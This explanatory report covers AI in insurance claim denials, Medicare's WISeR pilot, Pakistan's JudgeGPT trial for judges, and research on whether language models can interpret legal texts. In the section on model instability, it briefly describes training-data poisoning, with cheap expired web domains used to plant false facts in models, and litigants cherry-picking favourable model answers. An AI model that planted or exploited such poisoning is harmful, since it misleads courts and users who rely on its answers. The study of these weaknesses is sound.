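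Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, but they can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code, data or medical guidelines behind it. UnitedHealth must also produce performance and pay records for coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether anyone had a reason to follow the predictions. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company must name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

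The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had reset the deadlines for expert evidence and class certification. UnitedHealth then asked to amend its answer, as UnitedHealth Group's *Notice of Hearing on Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) records. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients oppose a late defence to one of their theories of damages, that they overpaid for insurance that didn't deliver what it promised.

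### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers have good reasons to want software in this process. Most claims are routine, and a program can approve them at once. It also gives the same answer to identical claims, which doctors often don't. Some care is also wasteful. When Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the PxDx case, it relied on Muney's explanation that the system was meant to catch unneeded or even harmful care. Muney told ProPublica that the system had saved billions of dollars and that everyone gains when health care costs less. Congress expected private Medicare plans to control costs too, and the federal agency that runs Medicare accepts that reviewing claims can "reduce inappropriate utilization".

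Careful human review would also be expensive. If Cigna's directors had spent five minutes on each of those 300,000 denials, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna might well have paid many of the claims instead, and its customers would have covered some of that cost through their premiums.

These arguments are much stronger for automatic approvals than for automatic denials. An insurer loses money when software wrongly approves a claim, so it has a strong reason to find the mistake. When software wrongly denies a claim, the patient pays or goes without care, and the insurer may never learn of the mistake because few patients appeal. Consistency can make this worse, since one wrong entry in a list of code combinations will deny every patient whose claim matches it. Letting software approve claims while a doctor examines each proposed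 denial would keep much of the speed, but it would save insurers less money because the savings come from denials.

Even that arrangement could bias the doctors, because they would see only the claims that the software had not approved. Triage may bias radiologists in a similar way.

### Which decisions the law reserves for a clinician

California already allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the PxDx plaintiffs rely partly on that older rule. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, expressly applies the rule to software. An AI system or other software tool may still approve care, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and it may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. A qualified clinician must determine medical necessity after considering the treating provider's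 recommendation, the patient's clinical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances.

Other states have chosen different wording, and the differences matter for a system like PxDx.

| Rule | What it reserves or forbids |
|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Only a qualified clinician may deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, wholly or partly |
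| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force July 2026) | A medical director must personally review each denial for medical necessity and use independent judgement |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (in force January 2026) | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a full or partial denial before the insurer issues it |

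An insurer could argue that a doctor's quick signature satisfies the Nebraska rule, because the software would then no longer be the only basis for the denial. That argument would be much harder to make in Texas, where the law bars software from making even part of the determination. Arizona's wording addresses batch signing most directly.

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The agency's 2024 guidance allows an insurer to use tools like nH Predict to predict the length of a stay, but not to end the stay on that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets Medicare's requirements. UnitedHealth's physicians comply if they do what the company's court filing describes, but not if the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

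Insurers face deadlines for making decisions, but none of these rules sets a minimum time for a doctor's review. The California and Medicare Advantage rules instead specify the information that someone must consider, which is probably the better approach. A five-minute minimum would waste time on claims with an obvious coding error and be far too short for a complicated nursing stay. But regulators can enforce a duty to consider the records only if they can tell whether the doctor opened them. A log of which documents a reviewer viewed, and for how long, would be better evidence than a signature.

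State laws also have limited reach. Many large employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Federal law largely shields these plans from state insurance regulation, and it also governs most aspects of Medicare Advantage. An employee in Los Angeles whose employer pays for care this way may therefore have less protection under SB 1120 than a neighbour with the same insurer's name on his card.

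### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The federal government is now testing a similar arrangement in traditional Medicare, which has required prior authorisation for relatively few services. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It covers a limited set of services the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. The concern about waste is well founded. By the government's count, Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose from about $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024.

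Private technology companies use AI to compare each request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. A provider can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes. It can also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The government pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. If a hypothetical procedure costs $10,000 and the company's share is 10%, the company could earn $1,000 if its clinician refuses the procedure and nothing if she approves it. The clinician may not receive any of that money, but her employer chooses how many cases she handles in a day and what information appears on her screen. The quality adjustment and the right to resubmit reduce the company's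 incentive to refuse too often. They would do so more reliably if the company also lost money whenever a refusal was reversed, and if auditors examined uncontested refusals.

The law requires the government to evaluate how the pilot affects spending and quality of care, but after nine months it is too early to do so. A fall in spending wouldn't show that WISeR works, because refusing either necessary or wasteful operations saves money. To tell the two apart, the evaluators would need to follow the patients whose requests were refused and have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those in which the provider gave up.

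## Pakistan's trial of an AI assistant for judges

More than 1,500 Pakistani trial judges have taken part in a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that answers legal questions and helps with writing. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report in *Courts of Tomorrow* that courts where more judges had the tool and were trained to use it resolved more cases, with no rise in appeals. The trial gives useful evidence of how training changes what judges ask AI to do. Its evidence that courts became faster is weaker than it looks, and it didn't measure whether judges accepted wrong answers.

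### The backlog and the tool

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In 2024 its courts had about 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in the trial courts, where judges have little help with research or drafting.

The researchers built the chatbot JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches a library of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge types a question, the software chooses search terms, finds the ten passages that match them best and sends these to the model with the question. The model writes an answer with footnotes that open the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given.

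This makes invented citations less likely but doesn't prevent wrong answers. The search relies on keywords, so a judge who asks about eviction might miss a ruling that uses the word "ejectment". The model can also misread a passage the search finds.

In March 2025 Pakistan's Supreme Court endorsed AI as a way to make courts more efficient but insisted that it support judges, not replace them, according to a brief by the think tank IPRI (2025). The news site Nukta reports that the court warned of automation bias and cited a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its legal outputs. The court also called for national guidelines on how judges may use AI, according to CW Pakistan.

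### How the trial worked

The trial had three groups, drawn from 118 district courts.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 487 in March 2024, 492 in September 2024, 218 in February 2025 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

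Each course had six lectures by Ash, plus assignments and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and were taught to check its answers against the sources.

Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge, so the researchers asked each judge which court he or she served in to link judges to district totals. They calculated each district's exposure by dividing the number of judges who started targeted training in the first batch, in March 2024, by the number working there in 2023. The median exposure is 0.20, which is equivalent to four judges out of 20.

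They then tested whether districts with higher exposure improved more in 2024, compared with their own records for 2021 to 2023. In simplified form, the model is

cases resolved in 2024 = district's usual level + national change + β × exposure + staffing adjustments.

The estimate of β is 9,239 cases. At the median exposure of 0.20, this means about 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The table shows this result and the two main measures of quality, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

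| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per district per year, at median exposure | +1,848 | +1,612 to +2,083 |
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, at median exposure (average 19.4) | −0.17 | −0.36 to +0.02 |
| How often a language model preferred a judge's later opinions to earlier ones (control group 42%) | +17 percentage points | 0 to +34 points |

Mehmood and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,000 random reshufflings of the treatment assignments, with another method of calculating uncertainty, and with each region left out in turn. The increase in resolved cases was robust to all of these checks. The fall in appeals was less stable and was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. Judges with the tool didn't report working longer hours, so extra effort probably doesn't explain the increase in resolved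 cases.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the increase

*Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the trial's October 2024 analysis plan, reports that 979 judges signed up in the first round and 492 of them had to wait until September. A lottery decided which volunteers received JudgeGPT first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. A district could therefore have high exposure because its judges were unusually keen on new technology, and such a district might have sped up in 2024 anyway. High- and low-exposure districts had similar caseloads and staffing beforehand, which reduces this concern but doesn't show that they would have stayed similar. Adjusting for the share of judges who volunteered would isolate the effect of the lottery, but the published models don't do this.

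The estimate also implies a surprisingly large effect per judge. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month than the usual 115. For the 487 judges in the first batch, that comes to about 225,000 extra cases a year. All JudgeGPT users together held only about 60,000 conversations with it between March and December 2024. Nearly four extra cases per conversation is hard to believe, even though a good template or a better way of organising a ruling can save time in many cases.

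The data have problems too. The summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, although a share can't exceed 1. If this isn't a reporting error, a few districts with impossible values may have strongly influenced the result. Leaving out one region at a time guards against this somewhat, but the researchers report only that the estimate stayed positive. An alternative model uses the number of treated judges instead of their share, and with full controls its 95% interval just includes zero. The national total of resolved cases also rose sharply, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. When totals change that much, a 6% effect is easy to confuse with differences in how districts recovered or kept records.

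One weakness may have made any benefit look smaller than it was. The analysis counts the 492 judges who had to wait as untreated, although they got the tool for the last months of 2024.

JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, since judges spend about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing. The tool costs about $6.50 a month per active user, not counting the labour of building and maintaining it, and a judge earns about $12,300 a year. A gain of less than 1% in a judge's output would therefore cover that cost, provided that the rulings were as good as before.

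### What training changed

Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges with generic training. The targeted course included five assignments that required AI, which explains some of the difference, but the gap kept widening long after the three-week course ended. The number of active users eventually fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, about 15% of registered accounts.

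Targeted training also changed what judges used JudgeGPT for. Compared with judges who had generic training, they devoted a larger share of their use to improving text and summarising documents, which the course had recommended, and a smaller share to open legal questions, which it had warned about.

The advice makes sense because some of these tasks take more work to check than others. A judge who asks JudgeGPT to correct the grammar of an order can compare the result with her original. She still has to read closely, since changing "may" to "shall" can change a person's rights, but she needs no other source. One judge in the trial asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. The footnotes help a judge check such an answer, as the highlighted quotations do in Los Angeles's Default Assistant, but she would need to do a new search to find out whether JudgeGPT missed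 a more recent ruling.

JudgeGPT's hidden instructions invited judges to use it for research and drafting, but nothing stopped them from asking who should win a case, so this division of labour was not the result of a prohibition. One judge described a quarrel between two brothers over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" In about a fifth of prompts, judges delegated this kind of work, asking the model to choose an outcome, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance.

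A ban on such requests would be hard to enforce, because judges could ask ChatGPT instead. It would also be hard to define, because a general question about bail law can easily turn into a question about whether to release a particular defendant. Training avoids both problems by changing what judges want to ask. But judges can ignore their training, and open legal questions still made up about 40% of the average judge's use.

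Training probably increased the number of risky questions even as it reduced their share. Suppose half of an untrained judge's 50 prompts are open legal questions, compared with a third of a trained judge's 200. The untrained judge would have asked 25 such questions and the trained judge about 67. Training could still be an improvement if trained judges check the answers more carefully, but the trial has no data on how often anyone checked.

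The trial also can't show that training was necessary for the gains in court output. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* claims that most of the gains disappear without training. But judges with generic training received JudgeGPT in February 2025, after the available court records end, so nobody has measured how it affected the number of cases they resolved.

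Even the survey results are uncertain. Overall, targeted training raised the share of JudgeGPT users who reported using AI at least weekly by about 14 percentage points. But the judges who started in 2024 came from an earlier recruitment round, so the fairest comparison uses only those who started in February 2025. In that comparison, the increase is about 8 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to +21.

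### Whether the rulings were as good

Appeal rates would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, and they showed none, but they are a poor measure of smaller changes. The records cover appeals that other judges in the same district courts heard, and parties filed only about 19 of these for every 1,000 resolved cases. As with insurance denials, the count leaves out people who had good grounds to appeal but didn't. Fluent legal English may even discourage appeals that a clumsier ruling would have provoked. Reversals would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues couldn't use them because higher courts take years to decide.

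To measure writing quality, the researchers used GPT-5-mini to compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The comparison covers only 259 judges, who submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course and may have chosen their best work. Random assignment also predicted use of JudgeGPT only weakly in this small sample, which makes the estimate less reliable than its interval suggests.

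Two Pakistani lawyers checked the model's scoring on 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which came first. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73%, excluding ties. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a lawyer in this task, but lawyers often disagree about which opinion is better. GPT-5-mini might also give higher scores to prose that another language model has polished, and the treated judges' opinions contained more text that a detection program classed as AI-generated.

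The lawyers and the model assessed each opinion without the evidence or the parties' arguments, so they could not determine whether the ruling was correct. They could credit a judge for stating the facts clearly even if she had left one out.

The trial didn't measure whether judges deferred to JudgeGPT's wrong answers. That would require knowing whether each answer was right and what the judge did with it. The researchers used a language model to sort the conversations by task, but gave it only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies. They also don't report a hallucination rate for the tool. JudgeGPT draws on legal databases, but that doesn't guarantee correct answers. A 2024 Stanford study found that two commercial legal research tools that also draw on such databases made mistakes in 17 to 33% of queries, although their makers say the tools have since improved.

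The researchers could fill much of this gap with data they already have. The platform stores full conversations, so lawyers could check a sample of JudgeGPT's answers and see whether the wrong ones appear in the opinions judges submitted. Planting errors, as researchers have done with doctors, would be indefensible in live cases but harmless in a course assignment about an invented dispute. The lawyers should also mark questions on which Pakistani courts disagree and check whether JudgeGPT's answers mentioned the disagreement. If the answers always give the same side's reading, trial courts could converge on a reading that no higher court has chosen, and appeals might even fall.

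Ideally, an independent team would do this work, because Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built the tool, and Ash taught the courses. They declare no financial interest and registered the trial in advance, but their original plan didn't include the district court records among the main outcomes because they didn't yet have access to them.

### What American federal judges report

American judges have started using AI without a trial of this kind. A Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges found that more than 60% had used at least one popular AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used AI daily or weekly, according to *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026). In Pakistan's control group, which had no access to JudgeGPT, 55% said they used AI at least once or twice a week. Those judges had volunteered for a course on technology, so they are probably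 keener on it than their colleagues. Because many of them already used AI, the trial partly compared JudgeGPT with chatbots that judges had found for themselves, rather than with work done without AI.

The survey measures how often judges use AI, not how well, but interviews give some idea of what they do with it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, told Wu that he uses AI to build timelines and suggest questions for hearings. He sometimes has it draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case, which keeps the draft from influencing the outcome. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a state court in Florida, said his court also asks AI whether the law in a party's filings is good. That is closer to the open legal questions the Pakistani course discouraged, though he and other judges say most answers link to the legal authorities.

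In 2025 two US federal judges issued documents containing errors such as nonexistent cases and false quotations. They blamed the errors on a clerk and an intern who had used AI. One of the judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey, responded by banning generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers. Lawyers in the two cases had spotted the mistakes, which anyone can do by looking up the citations. They would have found it much harder to show that AI had led a judge to choose one defensible reading of a statute over another.

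## Language models as interpreters of legal texts

In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on a US federal appeals court, published the questions he had asked two chatbots about a word in an insurance policy, and their answers. He suggested that language models might help judges find out what ordinary people mean by a word. Researchers have since found that models' answers to short questions about words are unstable. Two researchers gave models whole cases that federal judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the models followed the law in the case files more closely than the judges did.

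### The trampoline case

James Snell had insurance for his landscaping work. He installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. A child was allegedly injured on the edge, and the insurer refused to defend Snell in the lawsuit. The policy didn't define "landscaping", so Snell and the insurer argued about the word's everyday meaning. A district court consulted dictionaries and decided that Snell's work on the trampoline wasn't landscaping.

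In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) ruled for the insurer on another ground. Snell had said in his application that he didn't install recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. The chatbots' answers therefore didn't affect the result. Newsom described them in a concurrence, a separate opinion that doesn't bind other courts.

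Newsom had spent hours on the word "landscaping" before he saw that the case could be decided without it. He couldn't tell from dictionaries whether landscaping had to involve plants or be decorative. The trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him in photographs, but he couldn't say why, and he distrusted decisions based on instinct. His clerk then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Its definition covered changes made "for aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths and fences. When asked about the trampoline, ChatGPT replied that installing one could count as landscaping, while Google's Bard replied that the answer depended on the definition and was "a matter of opinion".

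Newsom's argument for taking such answers seriously has five steps.

1. Courts should give undefined words in a legal text their ordinary meaning, the one they have in everyday speech.
2. Language models train on hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads, and much of this is everyday writing.
3. This training lets a model predict how people use a word in context. For example, it can distinguish a bat that flies from a bat that hits a baseball.
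4. A model's account of a word is therefore evidence of the word's ordinary meaning.
5. This evidence is cheap and fairly transparent. Judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, but they can publish their questions and a model's answers. Surveying the public for every case would be impractical, and databases of real usage depend on their compilers' choices.

He concluded only that judges should consider using models alongside dictionaries and their other tools. He also thought that asking about the trampoline had probably been a mistake. A judge should ask a model what a word generally means and apply that meaning to the facts herself. She should also try several wordings of the question and several models, and report the range of answers.

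The first step is disputed. Newsom is a textualist, who gives priority to what the words of a law ordinarily meant when legislators adopted it. Janeček and Sartor list eleven recognised kinds of interpretive argument, including arguments from ordinary meaning, precedent, purpose and history. In their park example, Tom's argument from purpose defeats the guard's argument from ordinary language, so even a perfect report of how people use the word "vehicle" would not settle whether Tom can bring his bicycle in.

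### A gun and the phrase "physically restrained"

Newsom returned to the subject in September 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" someone, and the Eleventh Circuit's earlier decisions required the judges to hold that Deleon had. Judge Rosenbaum (2024) accepted in her concurrence that those decisions were binding but argued that they were wrong. She looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately, combined the definitions, and concluded that the phrase applies only if the robber binds, confines or uses force on the victim's body.

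Newsom agreed with her. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but they consistently described restraint by bodily contact or some object. Newsom had been worried when Claude first gave him two different answers to the same question, but he came to see the variation as an advantage. People stopped in the street would also answer in slightly different words, he argued, and what their answers had in common would be the ordinary meaning.

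The case is a good test of that idea because judges have disagreed about the phrase for years. By Rosenbaum's count, at least five other federal appeals courts require more than a pointed gun, while four others take the same broad view as the Eleventh Circuit. Yet nothing in the models' answers indicated a dispute. Part of the reason is that Newsom asked about the phrase in general, which left the decision to the judge but also avoided the disputed point. Judges on both sides could accept a definition that mentions physical force or barriers and still disagree about whether a gun that keeps a cashier behind the counter meets it.

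### Whether a model reports ordinary usage

The weakest part of Newsom's argument is the inference that a model trained on everyday writing will report everyday usage. When someone asks what a word means, a model produces the kind of text that tends to follow such a question, and much of that text comes from reference works. It doesn't count how people have used the word. ChatGPT told Newsom that landscaping means "altering the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's definition was almost identical. Snell's lawyers had already given the court Wikipedia's definition, an activity that "modifies the visible features of an area of land". The resemblance doesn't prove that either chatbot relied on Wikipedia, but a judge who treats their answers as new evidence may be counting one party's exhibit three times.

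A single answer can also leave out less common usage. In a footnote, Newsom mentions that "toboggan" can mean a knitted hat in the American South, but ChatGPT's answer to him covered only the sled. The Eleventh Circuit hears cases from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so some of the people whose contracts it interprets presumably use the word to mean a hat.

Asking the same question many times may reveal such minority meanings. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran each of their prompts 100 times because they thought the distribution of answers was better evidence than the single best one. However, the distribution depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether a bicycle is a vehicle, and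 "no" the rest of the time. If each answer is a single word, then at temperature T

odds of "yes" to "no" = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/T).

| Temperature | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

Changing a setting can therefore make the same model seem divided or almost unanimous. This undermines Newsom's comparison with people in the street, because their agreement doesn't depend on a setting. The spread of a model's answers is evidence about public usage only if researchers have checked it against what people say.

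In a survey published in 2020, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked 2,835 people whether the word "vehicle" covers objects such as buses, bicycles and skateboards. Engel and McAdams used his results as their benchmark. In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate all the participants, with realistic demographic backgrounds, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers.

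Kruse's result is the best evidence here for Newsom's view, and a simulation costs far less than a survey. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the answers match for every object. Tobia's results had also been public for years, so GPT-4o may have learned from them. Judges would most want to use the method on words that nobody has surveyed.

Other researchers are more sceptical. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, with nine wordings of the question, and concluded that training on huge amounts of text doesn't by itself prepare a model to find ordinary meaning. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) distinguishes the epistemic gap (whether a model's answers measure what judges want to know) from the reliability gap (whether the answers are stable enough to use). Kruse's study helps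 address the epistemic gap for one well-studied word.

### How easily the answers change

Carissa Chen, a graduate student in law and economics, asked 16 commercial models 100 historical questions of interpretation, according to Harvard Law School. She ran more than 800,000 queries, about 500 per question on each model, and found several kinds of inconsistency.

- The same commercial model could give a different answer to an identical question a few months later.
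- Irrelevant remarks changed the answers. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced whether it called a tomato a vegetable. (Courts do decide such questions. In 1893 the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of an import tax.)
- Changes to a model's training data altered its answers to questions that had nothing to do with those changes.

Chen concluded that models can't pass as an "ordinary reader". Harvard's account omits how often the answers changed, which matters because an experiment with 800,000 queries can detect differences too small to matter to a court. People can also be swayed by irrelevant remarks. A fair comparison would give people the same remarks as the models and ask them the questions again a few months later.

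Newsom and his former clerk, Alana Frederick, discussed the study with Chen at Harvard. In much of their reply, they argued that judges shouldn't ask a model the question they have to decide, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable. Joel Erickson, who helped design the experiment, agreed that it should also test more general questions about meaning but expected the same instability.

The study also bears on whether someone could rig a model's answers. In 2024 Newsom thought it "almost inconceivable" that anybody could secretly add enough text to a training set to change a model's answers about a word. Chen cited work by Google researchers suggesting that $60 spent on expired web domains could be enough to plant a false fact. Planting one fact is surely easier than changing how a common word seems to be used, so Newsom may still be right about "landscaping". Litigants can more easily ask several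 models in several ways and show the court only the answer they like. Newsom recommends publishing every query, but a court would have trouble knowing whether a lawyer had left some out.

The choice of model can matter a great deal. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a summary for Vanderbilt Law School, Rizner describes an experiment that he and Matthew Krzus ran at Filevine, a legal software company. They asked five models whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. For example, a carpenter who has agreed to build a bookcase might get a much better offer for the same week. Some scholars think she should feel free to take it if she can pay the first customer for his loss and still be better off, while others think that breaking her promise would wrong him.

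Across 158,388 decisions, the models' recommendations differed as sharply as the scholars' views. Without special instructions, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated when a breach would be profitable, so the differences probably came from how they weighed promises, not from their arithmetic. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points, and left GPT-5's at 100%.

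A judge who asked GPT-5 the same question a hundred times would get the same answer each time, but she would have to ask another model to learn that the answer reflected one side of an old dispute. Rizner suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI could name a particular model in their contract. This would make the advice more predictable, but the parties would also be choosing a view of promises, perhaps without realising it.

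### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o a complete case, an appeal that other researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges and to law students. The appeal came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The case file had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it.

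Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. Law students had behaved in much the same way, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy but not detectably to precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

The experiment had only about eight judges for each version of the case, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, describes the effect as an influence "at the margins".

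In their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a problem that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. In the problem, which Lawtee explains in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The court has to choose which state's law governs the claim. The researchers varied the location of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to follow a rule or a standard. A rule makes one fact decisive, such as where the accident happened, while under a standard the judge weighs several considerations, for instance to find the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

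GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. With 61 judges, the 95% interval is roughly 40% to 65%. If the choice was between two states, the judges' accuracy as a group was not distinguishable from chance. They may well do better in court, where real people depend on the result.

This perfect score is compatible with Chen's findings because the tasks were different. Chen asked short questions about meaning, whereas Posner and Saran supplied the facts and the law to apply. A model can reliably apply a stated rule and still give inconsistent answers about what a word means.

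Neither experiment varied how well each side argued its case. A model that isn't swayed by a likeable defendant might still be swayed by a better brief, which would favour whichever side could afford better lawyers or software. Chen's finding about irrelevant remarks is a reason to test this before any court relies on a model's decision. Researchers could write a strong and a weak brief for each side, then give the model the same case twice, switching which side has the strong brief. If the winner changed with the briefs, the model's decision would depend on the quality of the advocacy.

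### Mistakes or judgement

In a passage from *Judge AI* quoted by Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, Posner and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o resembles law students, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

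The argument about students is circular. Experience makes judges better at many parts of their job, but it might also make them more willing to trust their impressions of a defendant. So judges could be better than students overall but worse at ignoring irrelevant facts.

The sympathy result also fits poorly with Posner and Saran's defence of judges as exercising moral judgement. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether the lower court followed precedent. If the judges had departed from precedent because it was unjust, they should have done so for the unsympathetic defendant too. Treating two people differently because one was described more kindly is usually considered a failure of impartiality.

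The judges have a better defence in the choice-of-law experiment. Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting every departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who applies a standard may be exercising legitimate discretion. Suppose the driver and his friend both live in one state and crash in another. One judge might give more weight to their shared home, and another to the place of the crash. If a competent lawyer could accept either view, there is no single correct result, and GPT-5's perfect score under the standard shows only that it agreed with the researchers' answer.

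Discretion can't explain all of the departures, because judges also made errors under the rule, where GPT-5 made none. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, as one would expect if some departures were discretionary, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only about 30 judges in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference. It shows that judges sometimes misapply a clear rule, but it doesn't show how many of their departures under the standard were mistakes.

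In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber draws a much more radical conclusion than Posner and Saran. He imagines a new country in 2030 that replaces its judges with a state-run language model called Judge.AI. Citizens can ask it beforehand whether an action would be legal, and it will rule exactly the same way if they are prosecuted. Kieffaber argues that textualists ultimately care only about predictability, so they must welcome this system. In his view, any objection to it is moral rather than textualist.

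A textualist can reject the first premise. She may want courts to follow the ordinary meaning of a statute because elected legislators voted for those words, and a machine that predictably misread them would defeat that purpose. Kieffaber rules this problem out by assuming that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect accuracy. But in the penumbra of a rule, people disagree about which reading is accurate.

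Current models would also fail Kieffaber's own test of predictability. He says that a despot who always rules in his own interest isn't predictable in the relevant sense, because he can change his mind whenever he likes. A company that can update its model at any time has the same power. A state could avoid this by permanently freezing one version, though citizens would still need to know that describing their plans slightly differently wouldn't change the model's answer.

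Posner wants people to keep deciding close cases even if they are no more accurate than a machine. He said in his lecture that if a decision is close enough to be a coin toss, a person should make the toss, because other people can then argue about the result. He also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but his belief that human judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones weakens this objection. His better argument is that judges belong to an institution in which other courts respond to their decisions and the public can hold them to account. That is a strong reason to give people the last word, but it doesn't show that a person has to make the first decision, since people could hear appeals from a machine.

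### What consistency can prove

Inconsistency in a model's answers is good evidence that a court shouldn't rely on them. If a remark about the colour red changes how a model classifies a tomato, the classification doesn't depend only on the meaning of the word. Consistency is much weaker evidence in a model's favour. GPT-5's advice on breaking contracts was perfectly consistent, but whether people should keep unprofitable promises remains an open question.

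Agreement among several models is somewhat better evidence. Chen suggests that when many models give the same answer under many wordings and conditions, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, the meaning may be clear. This could help sort easy cases from hard ones, but models learn from overlapping text and can share a mistake. Researchers should first try it on rules known to divide experts. They could ask the models whether pointing a gun at a cashier physically restrains him, or ask about points of Islamic law on which recognised schools differ. If the models all agreed on those too, their agreement would not be a reliable sign that a rule is clear.

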